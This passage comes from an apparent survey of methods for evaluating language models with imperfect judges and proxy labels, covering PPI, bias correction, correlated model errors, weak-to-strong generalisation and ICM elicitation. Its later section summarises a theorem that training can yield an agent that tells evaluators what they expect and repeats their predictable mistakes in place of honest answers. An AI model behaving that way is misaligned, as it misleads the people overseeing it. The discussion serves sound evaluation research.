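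Sometimes a researcher needs to know only whether a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that caps the chance of approving a model whose failure rate is too high. The test calculates the share of outputs that an imperfect judge would flag at that limit, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

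For instance, if the failure-rate limit is 25% and a judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes, a model exactly at the limit would have 30% of its outputs flagged. With 100 expert labels, 10,000 judge labels and a 5% chance of wrongly approving a model, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. With the expert labels alone, the model would need a failure rate of about 18% to pass, so even this fairly good judge helps only a little.

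In Feng and colleagues' experiments, tests based on PPI usually approved more of the deserving models than their own test did. A version of their test that was given the judge's exact error rates did better than both, which suggests that their test falls short mostly because it has to estimate those rates from few labels. The guarantee also relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate when the labelled set is extremely small or failures are rare.

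Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the observed labels most probable. It limits each error rate to a range computed from the expert labels. For example, if a judge passed 45 of 50 real successes, its estimated true positive rate (TPR) would have to fall between about 83% and 93%.

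If the true error rate lies outside the range assumed for it, the estimate is biased, and collecting more judge labels won't fix that. Accepting this risk can still be worthwhile when there are few expert labels. Shen and colleagues reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't group the items. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. In terms of root mean squared error, these reductions are up to about 5% and 16%.

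Researchers can also choose more carefully which items to send to the experts. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) estimated how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. They drew 20 random subsets and kept the one where the judge's correlation with other models was closest to its value on the full dataset. Human raters labeled only that subset. On average across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy.

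The method assumes that if a subset is typical of how models disagree with each other, it is also typical of how the judge disagrees with people. Unell and colleagues accept some bias to get smaller errors overall. A team that picks items this way can't treat them as a random sample for PPI.

### When removing a bias makes the labels worse

PPI corrects the average without modeling why the judge errs. Many researchers instead try to remove a particular bias. For a preference for long answers, for example, they add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model and fit the model to the judge's comparisons. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that one can't determine the size of the bias from those comparisons.

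Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, so the long answer scores 1 point higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. The long answer may be better by 1 point. The two may be equally good, with a length bias of 1 point. Or the short answer may be better by 1 point, with a length bias of 2. All three explanations predict the same comparisons, and the same holds for any number of answers as long as each has a fixed length.

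Using 48 sets of real judge verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that changing the assumed bias and refitting the quality scores made no difference to how well the model fit the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software that reports a "debiased" score therefore relies on a built-in assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Researchers can, however, measure a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first by showing it the same pair in both orders.

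Whether the correction helps therefore depends on whether length is unrelated to quality. In a controlled test where the two were unrelated, correcting five cheap judges raised the share of the five best answers they identified by 20 to 32 percentage points. Strong judges such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing, because they already found all the best answers. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the correction lowered the share of the best summaries identified from 52% to 43%. It also made results worse on Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers.

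A few trusted labels can help decide whether to enable the correction. Xu and colleagues enable it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, this rule never enabled a harmful correction in 60 test sets, though that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. However, even with 40 trusted comparisons, it enabled a useful correction only 59% of the time.

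When researchers control the answers, they can present the same content in a short and a long version. Any preference between the two must then come from length, so researchers can detect the length bias. JudgmentBench applied a similar idea to human judges by lengthening legal documents.

Telling a judge to ignore a surface feature can also make it miss real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which displayed citations. GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Strict instructions to ignore citations suppressed this kind of preference, but they also made the judges call a tie when one answer was moderately better. Two people had independently preferred the better answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

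The judges still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other answer was plainly wrong, so validating them only on obvious cases would not have revealed the problem. A judge like this would also miss a modest improvement from a new elicitation method. Zhao and colleagues did much better by having a model strip out the citations before a separate call compared the answers, which identified the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

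### Error rates from other models and easier items

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them across models would save expert labels, but it can make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

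The shared correction failed because the judge's errors depended on which model it was grading. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. No correction fully makes up for a judge this poor. PPI with separate expert labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

A shared correction can also mislead when the models' error rates are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring error rates for each model separately before considering a shared correction.

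Similarly, a team that can't get reliable verdicts on its hardest tasks may validate the judge on easier tasks that experts can grade, and apply the result to the rest. Error-rate correction then assumes that the judge's true and false positive rates are the same on both kinds of task. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) assumes that the judge's average error is the same, which is harder to satisfy because that error also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

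The judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 overstates a 50% success rate by 10 points and a 25% success rate by 20 points. If a team measured its average error on tasks with 50% success and applied it to tasks with 25% success, PPI would give 35%, while error-rate correction would give the true 25%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage of error-rate correction in simulations in which the success rate changed but the judge's error rates didn't.

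However, a judge's error rates will probably change on harder tasks. Lee and colleagues point out that the same judge can be more accurate on easier tasks, and Shen and colleagues warn that a single pair of error rates combines items of different difficulty. A judge may recognise a failure on an easy task because it can work out the answer itself, but on a hard task it may be no better than the agent at finding the answer, and the agent's mistakes may look more plausible.

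The invented figures below show how badly this can turn out.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 30% |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 55% |
| Error-rate correction, using rates from easy tasks | 80% | 53% |
| PPI, using average error from easy tasks | 80% | 57% |

Both corrected estimates are more than 20 points too high on the hard tasks, and PPI moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The validation still looks excellent because the judge agrees with experts 94% of the time on the easy tasks. Labeling more easy tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

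A team can look for warning signs by sorting its labelled items by difficulty and comparing the judge's error rates across the groups. If the FPR rises with difficulty, it is probably higher still on the ungraded tasks, but the team can only guess how much higher. A flat trend is only weakly reassuring, because the groups are small and harder tasks may be different in kind, like the plans that fool the camera in the vault example.

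A few labels on the hardest tasks are more useful than many on easy ones. In the invented example, 97% of the easy trajectories that the judge passes are real successes, compared with 49% of the hard ones. Experts who checked 20 of the hard trajectories that the judge passed would expect to find about ten failures.

### A procedure for a small team

A team comparing two elicitation methods with a model judge could proceed as follows.

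1. **Decide what difference matters.** To measure the gap between two methods to within 5 points, with success rates near 50%, a team needs about 770 expert labels per method, or about 480 with a judge like the one in the worked example. Running both methods on the same tasks usually reduces these numbers. With 100 labels per method, the margin grows to about 14 points, or about 11 with the judge, and a smaller measured gap could easily be chance.

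2. **Settle on the judge first.** Choose the judge and its prompt using separate practice items, then leave them alone. Feng and colleagues warn that picking the judge on the validation set makes the error guarantees invalid.

3. **Sample at random from each method.** Include the hardest tasks in the draw. Hide the method's name and the judge's verdict from the experts, since people tend to change their minds after reading a judge's reasoning.

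4. **Check the experts.** Ask a second expert to label 20 or 30 of the same trajectories independently. If the two agree little more often than chance, validating the judge against either of them is pointless until the criteria are clearer.

5. **Count the four outcomes for each method.** Calculate TPR, FPR and J, with intervals. If the judge passes 45 of 50 successes and 15 of 50 failures, the 95% intervals are still wide, at about 79% to 96% for the TPR and 19% to 44% for the FPR. When successes are rare, a random sample of 100 may contain too few to estimate the TPR at all.

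6. **Estimate each success rate with PPI, using the best weight and that method's own labels.** Calculate the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, keeping both methods' results on a task together. Put the experts-only estimate beside the result. If the judge barely narrows the interval, leave it out.

7. **Look at the hardest passes.** Have experts examine about 20 trajectories that the judge passed on the most difficult tasks. Keep these out of the PPI calculation, because the team chose them for having passed.

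8. **Report the uncorrected figures too.** Fiedler's checklist asks for the type of correction, the number of expert labels, whether the methods shared them, the judge's error rates and what the intervals cover. If J is low, or differs clearly between the two methods, the team should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a clearer winner.

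## When does a wrong label change which method wins?

Wrong labels change which method wins mainly when one method shares their mistakes more often than the other does. Random mistakes that are equally common in both directions shrink the measured gap between two methods but leave the better one ahead, given enough test items. Two sets of labels can both be 80% accurate even though one has only random mistakes and the other has mistakes that one method shares more often. An error rate estimated from a hundred trusted labels therefore isn't enough to show whether a comparison will pick the better method.

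### Random mistakes

Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no label with probability e, whatever the item is and whatever the methods answered. A method with true accuracy a scores a point when its answer is right and the label is intact, or when its answer is wrong and the label is too:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

As long as the label error rate e is below one half, a more accurate method still gets a higher score. At e = 0.1, true accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% for the supervisor, student and ceiling model become 58, 66 and 74%. PGR is then (66 − 58) / (74 − 58) = 0.5, the same as with correct labels, because the subtractions remove the constant e and the division removes the factor 1 − 2e. This holds only if the noise is confined to the test labels and the researcher trained the ceiling model on correct labels.

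Noise still shrinks the measured gap between two methods to 1 − 2e times its true size, so the number of test items needed to detect the gap grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)². The table compares two methods with true accuracies of 70% and 60%. Its last column assumes a separate random sample of 200 items for each method.

| Share of labels flipped | Measured accuracies | Items needed, relative to correct labels | Chance that the worse method scores higher |
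|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% and 60% | 1 | 2% |
| 10% | 66% and 58% | 1.6 | 5% |
| 20% | 62% and 56% | 3.0 | 11% |
| 40% | 54% and 52% | 28 | 34% |

Random noise can therefore pick the wrong winner in a small study, but only through bad luck, and a larger sample fixes it.

The result also depends on flips being equally likely in both directions. Suppose half the items violate some rule, and the labels miss 40% of the violations at random but never mark a safe item as a violation. One detector catches 90% of violations and clears 80% of safe items, so it is right 85% of the time. Another catches 80% and clears 88%, so it is right 84% of the time. Scored against these labels, the first gets 69% and the second gets 72%. Neither detector is more likely to miss the violations that the labels miss, but scoring against these labels gives too little credit for catching violations, which is the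 first detector's advantage.

### Mistakes that one method shares

Suppose the proxy is wrong on 20 of every 100 yes-or-no items. Method A is right on 90% of items, and its mistakes are independent of the proxy's. Method B repeats all the proxy's mistakes and is right on 90% of the other items.

| Out of 100 items | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Method right, label right | 72 | 72 |
| Method wrong, label wrong | 2 | 20 |
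| Method right, label wrong | 18 | 0 |
| Method wrong, label right | 8 | 8 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 72% |
| Measured accuracy | 74% | 92% |

The first two rows earn points, so B appears to win by 18 points when it really loses by 18. The two methods do equally well on the 80 items with correct labels, so the whole difference comes from the 20 with wrong labels, where A loses a point for nearly every item it gets right and B gains one for every item it gets wrong.

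The random and the shared case follow from one formula. If w is the share of items on which the method and the label are both wrong, then

measured accuracy = a − e + 2w

When the mistakes are unrelated, w is e(1 − a), which gives the earlier formula. In general, the worse method overtakes the better one when the true lead is smaller than twice the difference in w. A true lead of 5 points is reversed if the rival shares just three more of the label's mistakes per hundred items. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gap.

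### How often models share mistakes

Method B is an extreme case, but milder versions are common when a model supplies the labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* contains an apparent reversal in the ranking of two models. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. It passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model of the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

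Written and multiple-choice answers are different tests, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But all nine judges showed the same tendency across 39 models. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, each judge gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows the mechanism more directly, in simpler experiments that used a judge model's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the judge is marked correct, so the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

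The judge's labels also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correct answers where the judge was wrong. A perfect model would score 80% against a judge that is right 80% of the time. This is the worse problem for elicitation research, because a method that brings out knowledge the judge lacks will be marked wrong on the questions where that knowledge produces a correct answer.

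A researcher might hope to avoid shared mistakes by taking the judge from another family of models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a reason to expect little from this. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, 8.2% if the correlation between their errors were 0.26, and 9.8% if it were 0.36. The researchers measured those average correlations between and within model families, respectively, using one kind of probe on 15 open models. The measured share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%). With a second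 kind of probe, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a researcher would learn more from measuring the particular pair than from checking who made the models.

Some of the errors that models share can be detected without labels. The researchers asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they are certainly both wrong about the false one. In the models' text answers on three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair agreed on were false, and this check established a lower bound of 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent, so it finds less in models that contradict themselves less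 often.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges, with an average correlation φ between their errors, is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

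Kohli's gold labels are majority votes of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. That would make the judges better than they look, but their votes would be no more independent.

### A ceiling with the same mistakes

PGR is especially vulnerable because researchers use gold labels both to train the ceiling model and to score it. If those labels are really proxy labels, the ceiling model can learn their mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 90% and a properly trained ceiling 95%, and that none of them shares the proxy's mistakes. A ceiling trained on the proxy labels would learn those mistakes and behave like method B.

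| Ceiling trained on | Scored against | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | True labels | 60% | 90% | 95% | 0.86 |
| True labels | Proxy labels | 56% | 74% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Proxy labels | True labels | 60% | 90% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Proxy labels | Proxy labels | 56% | 74% | 92% | 0.5 |

A ceiling model trained on wrong labels can make PGR too high or too low. If the ceiling is scored against the truth, it is too low, and the student seems to have recovered far more than the whole gap. If the ceiling is scored against the labels it learned from, it is too high, and an excellent student seems to have recovered only half the gap. The second error is harder to notice because a PGR of 0.5 looks normal, whereas a PGR above 1 is a sign that something is wrong.

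Correct labels don't guarantee a true upper limit either. In 180 training runs for *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, training on true labels raised the large model's accuracy by an average of 11.2 points. Training it on the weak supervisor's labels raised it by 7.4 points, and the supervisor was 4.1 points above the untrained large model, which gives a PGR of 0.46. But the supervisor was right on some items that the model trained on true labels got wrong, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels learned to answer 42% of those items correctly. If the ceiling includes every item that either the supervisor or the model trained on true labels got right, it rises to 14.1 points and the PGR falls to 0.33. That lower figure is pessimistic, because a student could reach this ceiling only if it could tell which model was right on each item.

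### Rare events

When a proxy looks for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if its error rate is small. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are violations, and the proxy flags 90% of violations and 2% of safe actions. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags 90 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 safe actions. Only 90 of the 288 flags, about 31%, are correct, although the proxy labels 97.9% of all actions correctly.

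Scoring detectors against these labels gives strange results. The table compares a perfect detector with one that flags 50 real violations and 100 cases that the proxy wrongly labels as violations.

| Detector | True precision | True recall | Precision against the labels | Recall against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 90% | 31% |
| Shares the proxy's false alarms | 33% | 50% | 100% | 52% |

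The second detector wins on both measures. Accuracy would hardly distinguish the perfect detector, which scores 97.9%, from one that never flags anything, which scores 97.1%.

AUROC, the usual metric when one answer is much more common, doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect detector scores only 0.66 against these labels. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the detectors' scores, the detectors keep their ranking, but every gap between them shrinks to about 31% of its true size, so a researcher needs roughly ten times as many items to detect it. Side effects in agentic tasks, where Lù and colleagues found mostly false alarms, fit this description. Experts could remove the false alarms by checking only the flagged actions, which would take 288 verdicts instead of 10,000, but they would still miss the ten violations that the proxy didn't flag.

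### Equally accurate labels, unequal training

The pattern of mistakes also matters when labels are used for training. Wen and colleagues worried that their unsupervised method succeeded only because pretrained models tolerate some wrong labels. To test this, they randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as their method's labels, and showed each set to Llama models as worked examples in a long prompt. The model-generated labels always gave substantially better results. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better, so that even the wrong ones are consistent with a single concept.

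Burns and colleagues ran what looks like the same comparison and got the opposite result. Their supervisors and students were simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their mistakes perfectly. It largely did, and ended up hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to a supervisor's labels. The student roughly recovered the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had averaged out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

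The two findings are probably compatible. Wen and colleagues' labels came from the same model that later learned from them, so the wrong labels reflected mistakes it was already inclined to make, and it learned few new ones. In the other experiment, the mistakes came from a weaker supervisor. Burns and colleagues also had more data, with 13,000 training labels over which random flips could cancel out, while a prompt holds far fewer (160 in one of Wen and colleagues' tasks). Nobody has separated these explanations by trying both sets of labels with both ways of training.

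In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor had labelled the answer correct, so the student could match the supervisor's labels just by reading that sentence. The supervisor's accuracy hadn't changed, but average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. An extra training term that rewards the student for confident answers of its own had achieved a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but achieved only 0.046 with the supervisor's label in the question. A researcher therefore needs to know how easily the student can predict the mistakes in a set of labels, as well as how accurate the labels are.

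The best method can also depend on the labeling budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on labels from a much smaller model, then on correct labels, which they assumed cost ten times as much. With a budget worth 65 correct labels, buying only the cheap labels worked best and gave 70% accuracy. With a budget worth 257, the best mix was still nine-tenths cheap labels and gave 77%. With a budget worth 4,097, buying only correct labels worked best and gave 87%.

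The best method depended on the budget. At the smallest and largest of these budgets, adding two worked examples to the prompt before fine-tuning did best. At a budget of 257, using the correct labels for the items the partly trained model was least certain about did best, by about 2 points. Larger models needed fewer correct labels, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a general knowledge test with ten. For a capable model, a few trusted labels may help more than many weak ones, at least on tasks as familiar as these.

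### What feedback can't distinguish

All these examples assume that somebody could find out the truth and compare it with the proxy. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask what training can achieve when the truth is hidden from whoever gives the feedback. Their main theorem is about the two systems in the vault example, one that reports what it has inferred and one that reports what a human would conclude. In one of their own examples, an agent says whether a piece of code is correct and an engineer grades its answers.

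The theorem rests on five premises.

1. **Some facts are hidden from the evaluator.** The engineer can read the code but can't directly observe whether it contains a subtle flaw. Feedback can depend only on what the engineer observes, so the agent earns a reward when its answer matches the engineer's best guess.

2. **Honesty means reporting one's own best guess.** It differs from truthfulness, which means being right. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information the two coincide, so rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones.

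3. **The agent is capable.** In every situation that training covers, it gives the answers that earn the most reward.

4. **The training strategy is indifferent between capable agents.** It goes by their behaviour in training, and any agent that earns the most reward there could be the outcome.

5. **The evaluator is right throughout training but wrong somewhere else.** The engineer grades only code that engineers can judge, while the agent will later face code with flaws too subtle for them.

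Training may therefore produce an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of one that answers honestly. As in the vault example, the two agents give the same answers wherever the evaluator is right. The evaluator is right throughout training, so both agents earn the same rewards, and an indifferent strategy doesn't rule out the one that predicts verdicts. The two agents' answers differ only on the subtle flaws. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a test set, because the theorem predicts a tie on items with correct labels.

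A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. If the agent can predict those mistakes, every fully capable agent will learn to repeat them. For example, if the evaluator is predictably wrong on 20% of items, an agent that is always truthful scores 80 out of 100, while a perfect imitator scores 100. If the mistakes are pure noise, no agent can imitate them, and telling the truth remains the best policy. Whether the mistakes are predictable therefore determines which behaviour training rewards, as well as whether method A or B wins a comparison.

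The first theorem proves only that an honest agent isn't guaranteed, not that a dishonest one is likely. Real training favors some outcomes over others. The students trained by Burns and colleagues beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, and the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. These results don't refute the second theorem either, because the students never matched their labels perfectly. The same researchers warn that future models may be much better at imitating people than these students were at imitating small models, and the experiment that included the supervisor's opinion in the question suggests what could happen then.

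To avoid this result, a researcher has to drop one of its premises, most directly the premise that agents are judged by behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. If a tool could read what an agent believes about the code, training could favour agents whose answers match their beliefs. The tool would need testing on cases where someone knows what the model believes.

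Another way is to build in a preference between agents that earn equal rewards. The extra term for confident answers does this by letting a student keep its own answer when the supervisor's differs. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, but almost nothing when the supervisor was trivial to imitate.

Researchers can also improve the evaluator so that fewer facts stay hidden from it. For example, a judge can open the saved file instead of trusting the screenshot. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever become observable, and the theorem holds as long as the evaluator still errs in at least one kind of situation.

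Finally, a researcher might settle for an agent that is probably honest, and estimate how probable that is with experiments on tasks whose answers the researcher knows and the evaluator does not. Friedl and colleagues also list simplifying assumptions, such as that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Dropping these assumptions would make the problem harder, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world.

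## How far do conclusions from classification benchmarks depend on their labels?

Conclusions from classification benchmarks depend heavily on whether the gold label marks the most obvious difference between the items. When it does, several unsupervised methods perform nearly as well as training on gold labels. When another difference is more obvious, the same methods tend to pick up that one, even if the prompt specifies the difference the gold label marks.

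The best-known success is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the search method that Wen and colleagues use to label data without supervision. They tested it on four classification benchmarks whose gold labels come from very different sources.

### How ICM labels a dataset

ICM starts with a pretrained language model and a set of unlabelled items, such as claims that may be true or false. It searches for the labels that maximize a two-part score.

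The first part is mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one item's label, puts all the other items and their labels in the prompt, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every item and adds up the results:

P = sum over all items of log p(label | the item, all other items with their labels)

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. If the labels mark honesty and correct code as more harmless, they fit the ordinary meaning of the word, and the model can infer each label from the others. If they mark honesty and hacking as more harmless, they fit no familiar concept and are harder to predict. If the model gave each hidden label a probability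 of 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, P would be −0.42 and −2.77 respectively.

The second part is logical consistency. Calling all four claims true would also make every label easy to predict, so the algorithm counts contradictions, I, using a simple rule. Here the rule is that "A is more harmless than B" and "B is more harmless than A" can't both be true. The full score is

U = αP − I

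where α sets the weight of predictability. The researchers started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels.

Two thousand yes-or-no items have 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM therefore uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, a standard technique that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give eight items random labels and fix any contradictions.
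2. Pick another item, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.

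At the starting temperature of 10, the search keeps 61% of changes that lower U by 5, but only 8% once the temperature has dropped to 2. The search needed between two and four attempts per item on average. When all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps can correct early mistakes. Without the consistency rule, the search on the Alpaca benchmark almost always ended with the same label for every item.

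The researchers then show the finished labels to the model as worked examples in a long prompt, or fine-tune the model on them.

### Four benchmarks, four kinds of gold label

| Benchmark | Question for the model | Source of the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | The benchmark's final answer, plus a check of the steps by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
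| TruthfulQA | Is this answer to a question that invites a common misconception correct? | The benchmark's own answer key |
| Alpaca | Which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless? | Majority vote of four people |
| Author gender | Which of two blog posts did a man write? | The bloggers' own statements |

The next table shows test accuracy against these gold labels for Llama 3.1 models trained on different labels. The last column shows results for contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older unsupervised method that trains a small probe instead of the whole model.

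| Benchmark | Gold labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 60% (people's own accuracy) | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

ICM comes within about a point of training on gold labels on the three benchmarks that report a result for it. On Alpaca, the comparison is with training labels from a single annotator per pair, and ICM's labels predict the majority preference of four people 2.5 points better than the single annotator's labels do. A pretrained model may simply be good at guessing what most readers would prefer. Part of the lead could also be luck, since it amounts to about 23 of the 933 test pairs.

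Only the author-gender benchmark tests whether a method can elicit something that people can't judge well themselves. ICM beat people on it by about 20 points, which is the paper's best evidence that unsupervised labels can go beyond human supervision.

The GPT-4o column shows how a proxy label could have changed the conclusion. The researchers labeled each item with the majority of ten GPT-4o answers. On TruthfulQA, the model trained on these labels scored 10 points lower than the model trained on gold labels. ICM closed 97% of the gap between the untrained model, which scored about 60%, and the gold-trained ceiling. With a ceiling trained on GPT-4o's labels, the same ICM score would have closed 141% of the gap, and ICM would have appeared to beat full supervision.

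A high score is harder to interpret when the gold labels are opinions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments from crowd workers. On one dataset, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models tested, and training on them worked slightly better than training on human labels for three of the four. On another, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65% to 86% on everyday moral questions, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which outcome is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning. But the scores would look the same if the models had only learned what English-speaking crowd workers tend to say, particularly since the second dataset's creators discarded scenarios on which those workers disagreed.

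The study's test of social bias is similarly ambiguous. A model fails when it doesn't affirm a statement such as "women have the right to equal pay". ICM failed on 4.1% of statements, and the ordinary pretrained models on 12.0%. All the models failed less often when the statement said people *should* have the right. Some of the "failures" may therefore have been accurate answers about places where people lack the right in practice.

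### How much simpler methods recover

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) investigates which parts of ICM matter by applying much simpler methods to the same datasets. Fabien Roger, a co-author, had also worked on ICM.

The simplest approach was a prompt containing a few examples with random labels. These examples carry no information about which answers are right, but they show the model the task and how to answer. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a point of its accuracy with gold-labelled examples. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points over a prompt with no examples.

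The next method was bootstrapping. The researchers first had the model label some items with no examples in the prompt. They put eight of those predictions into a new prompt as if they were correct, had the model label a fresh set of items, and then used the new predictions as examples in the same way. They combined this with a consistency rule like ICM's. For instance, if two solutions to a GSM8K problem gave different answers, only the one the model was more confident in could count as correct.

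| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

These are shares of the gap between the untrained model and the same model with gold labels. A method can recover more than half of the gap without any information about the right answers, so a high percentage on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a method finds truth. However, random labels fall behind gold labels on GSM8K when the prompt has room for more examples. Accuracy stopped rising at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with gold labels.

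A stray space at the end of the prompt also affected the original comparison. The Llama models tend to follow a trailing space with a number instead of a word like "True". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labelled ones. Wen and colleagues also used the flawed prompt for ICM, so ICM's scores may be too low as well.

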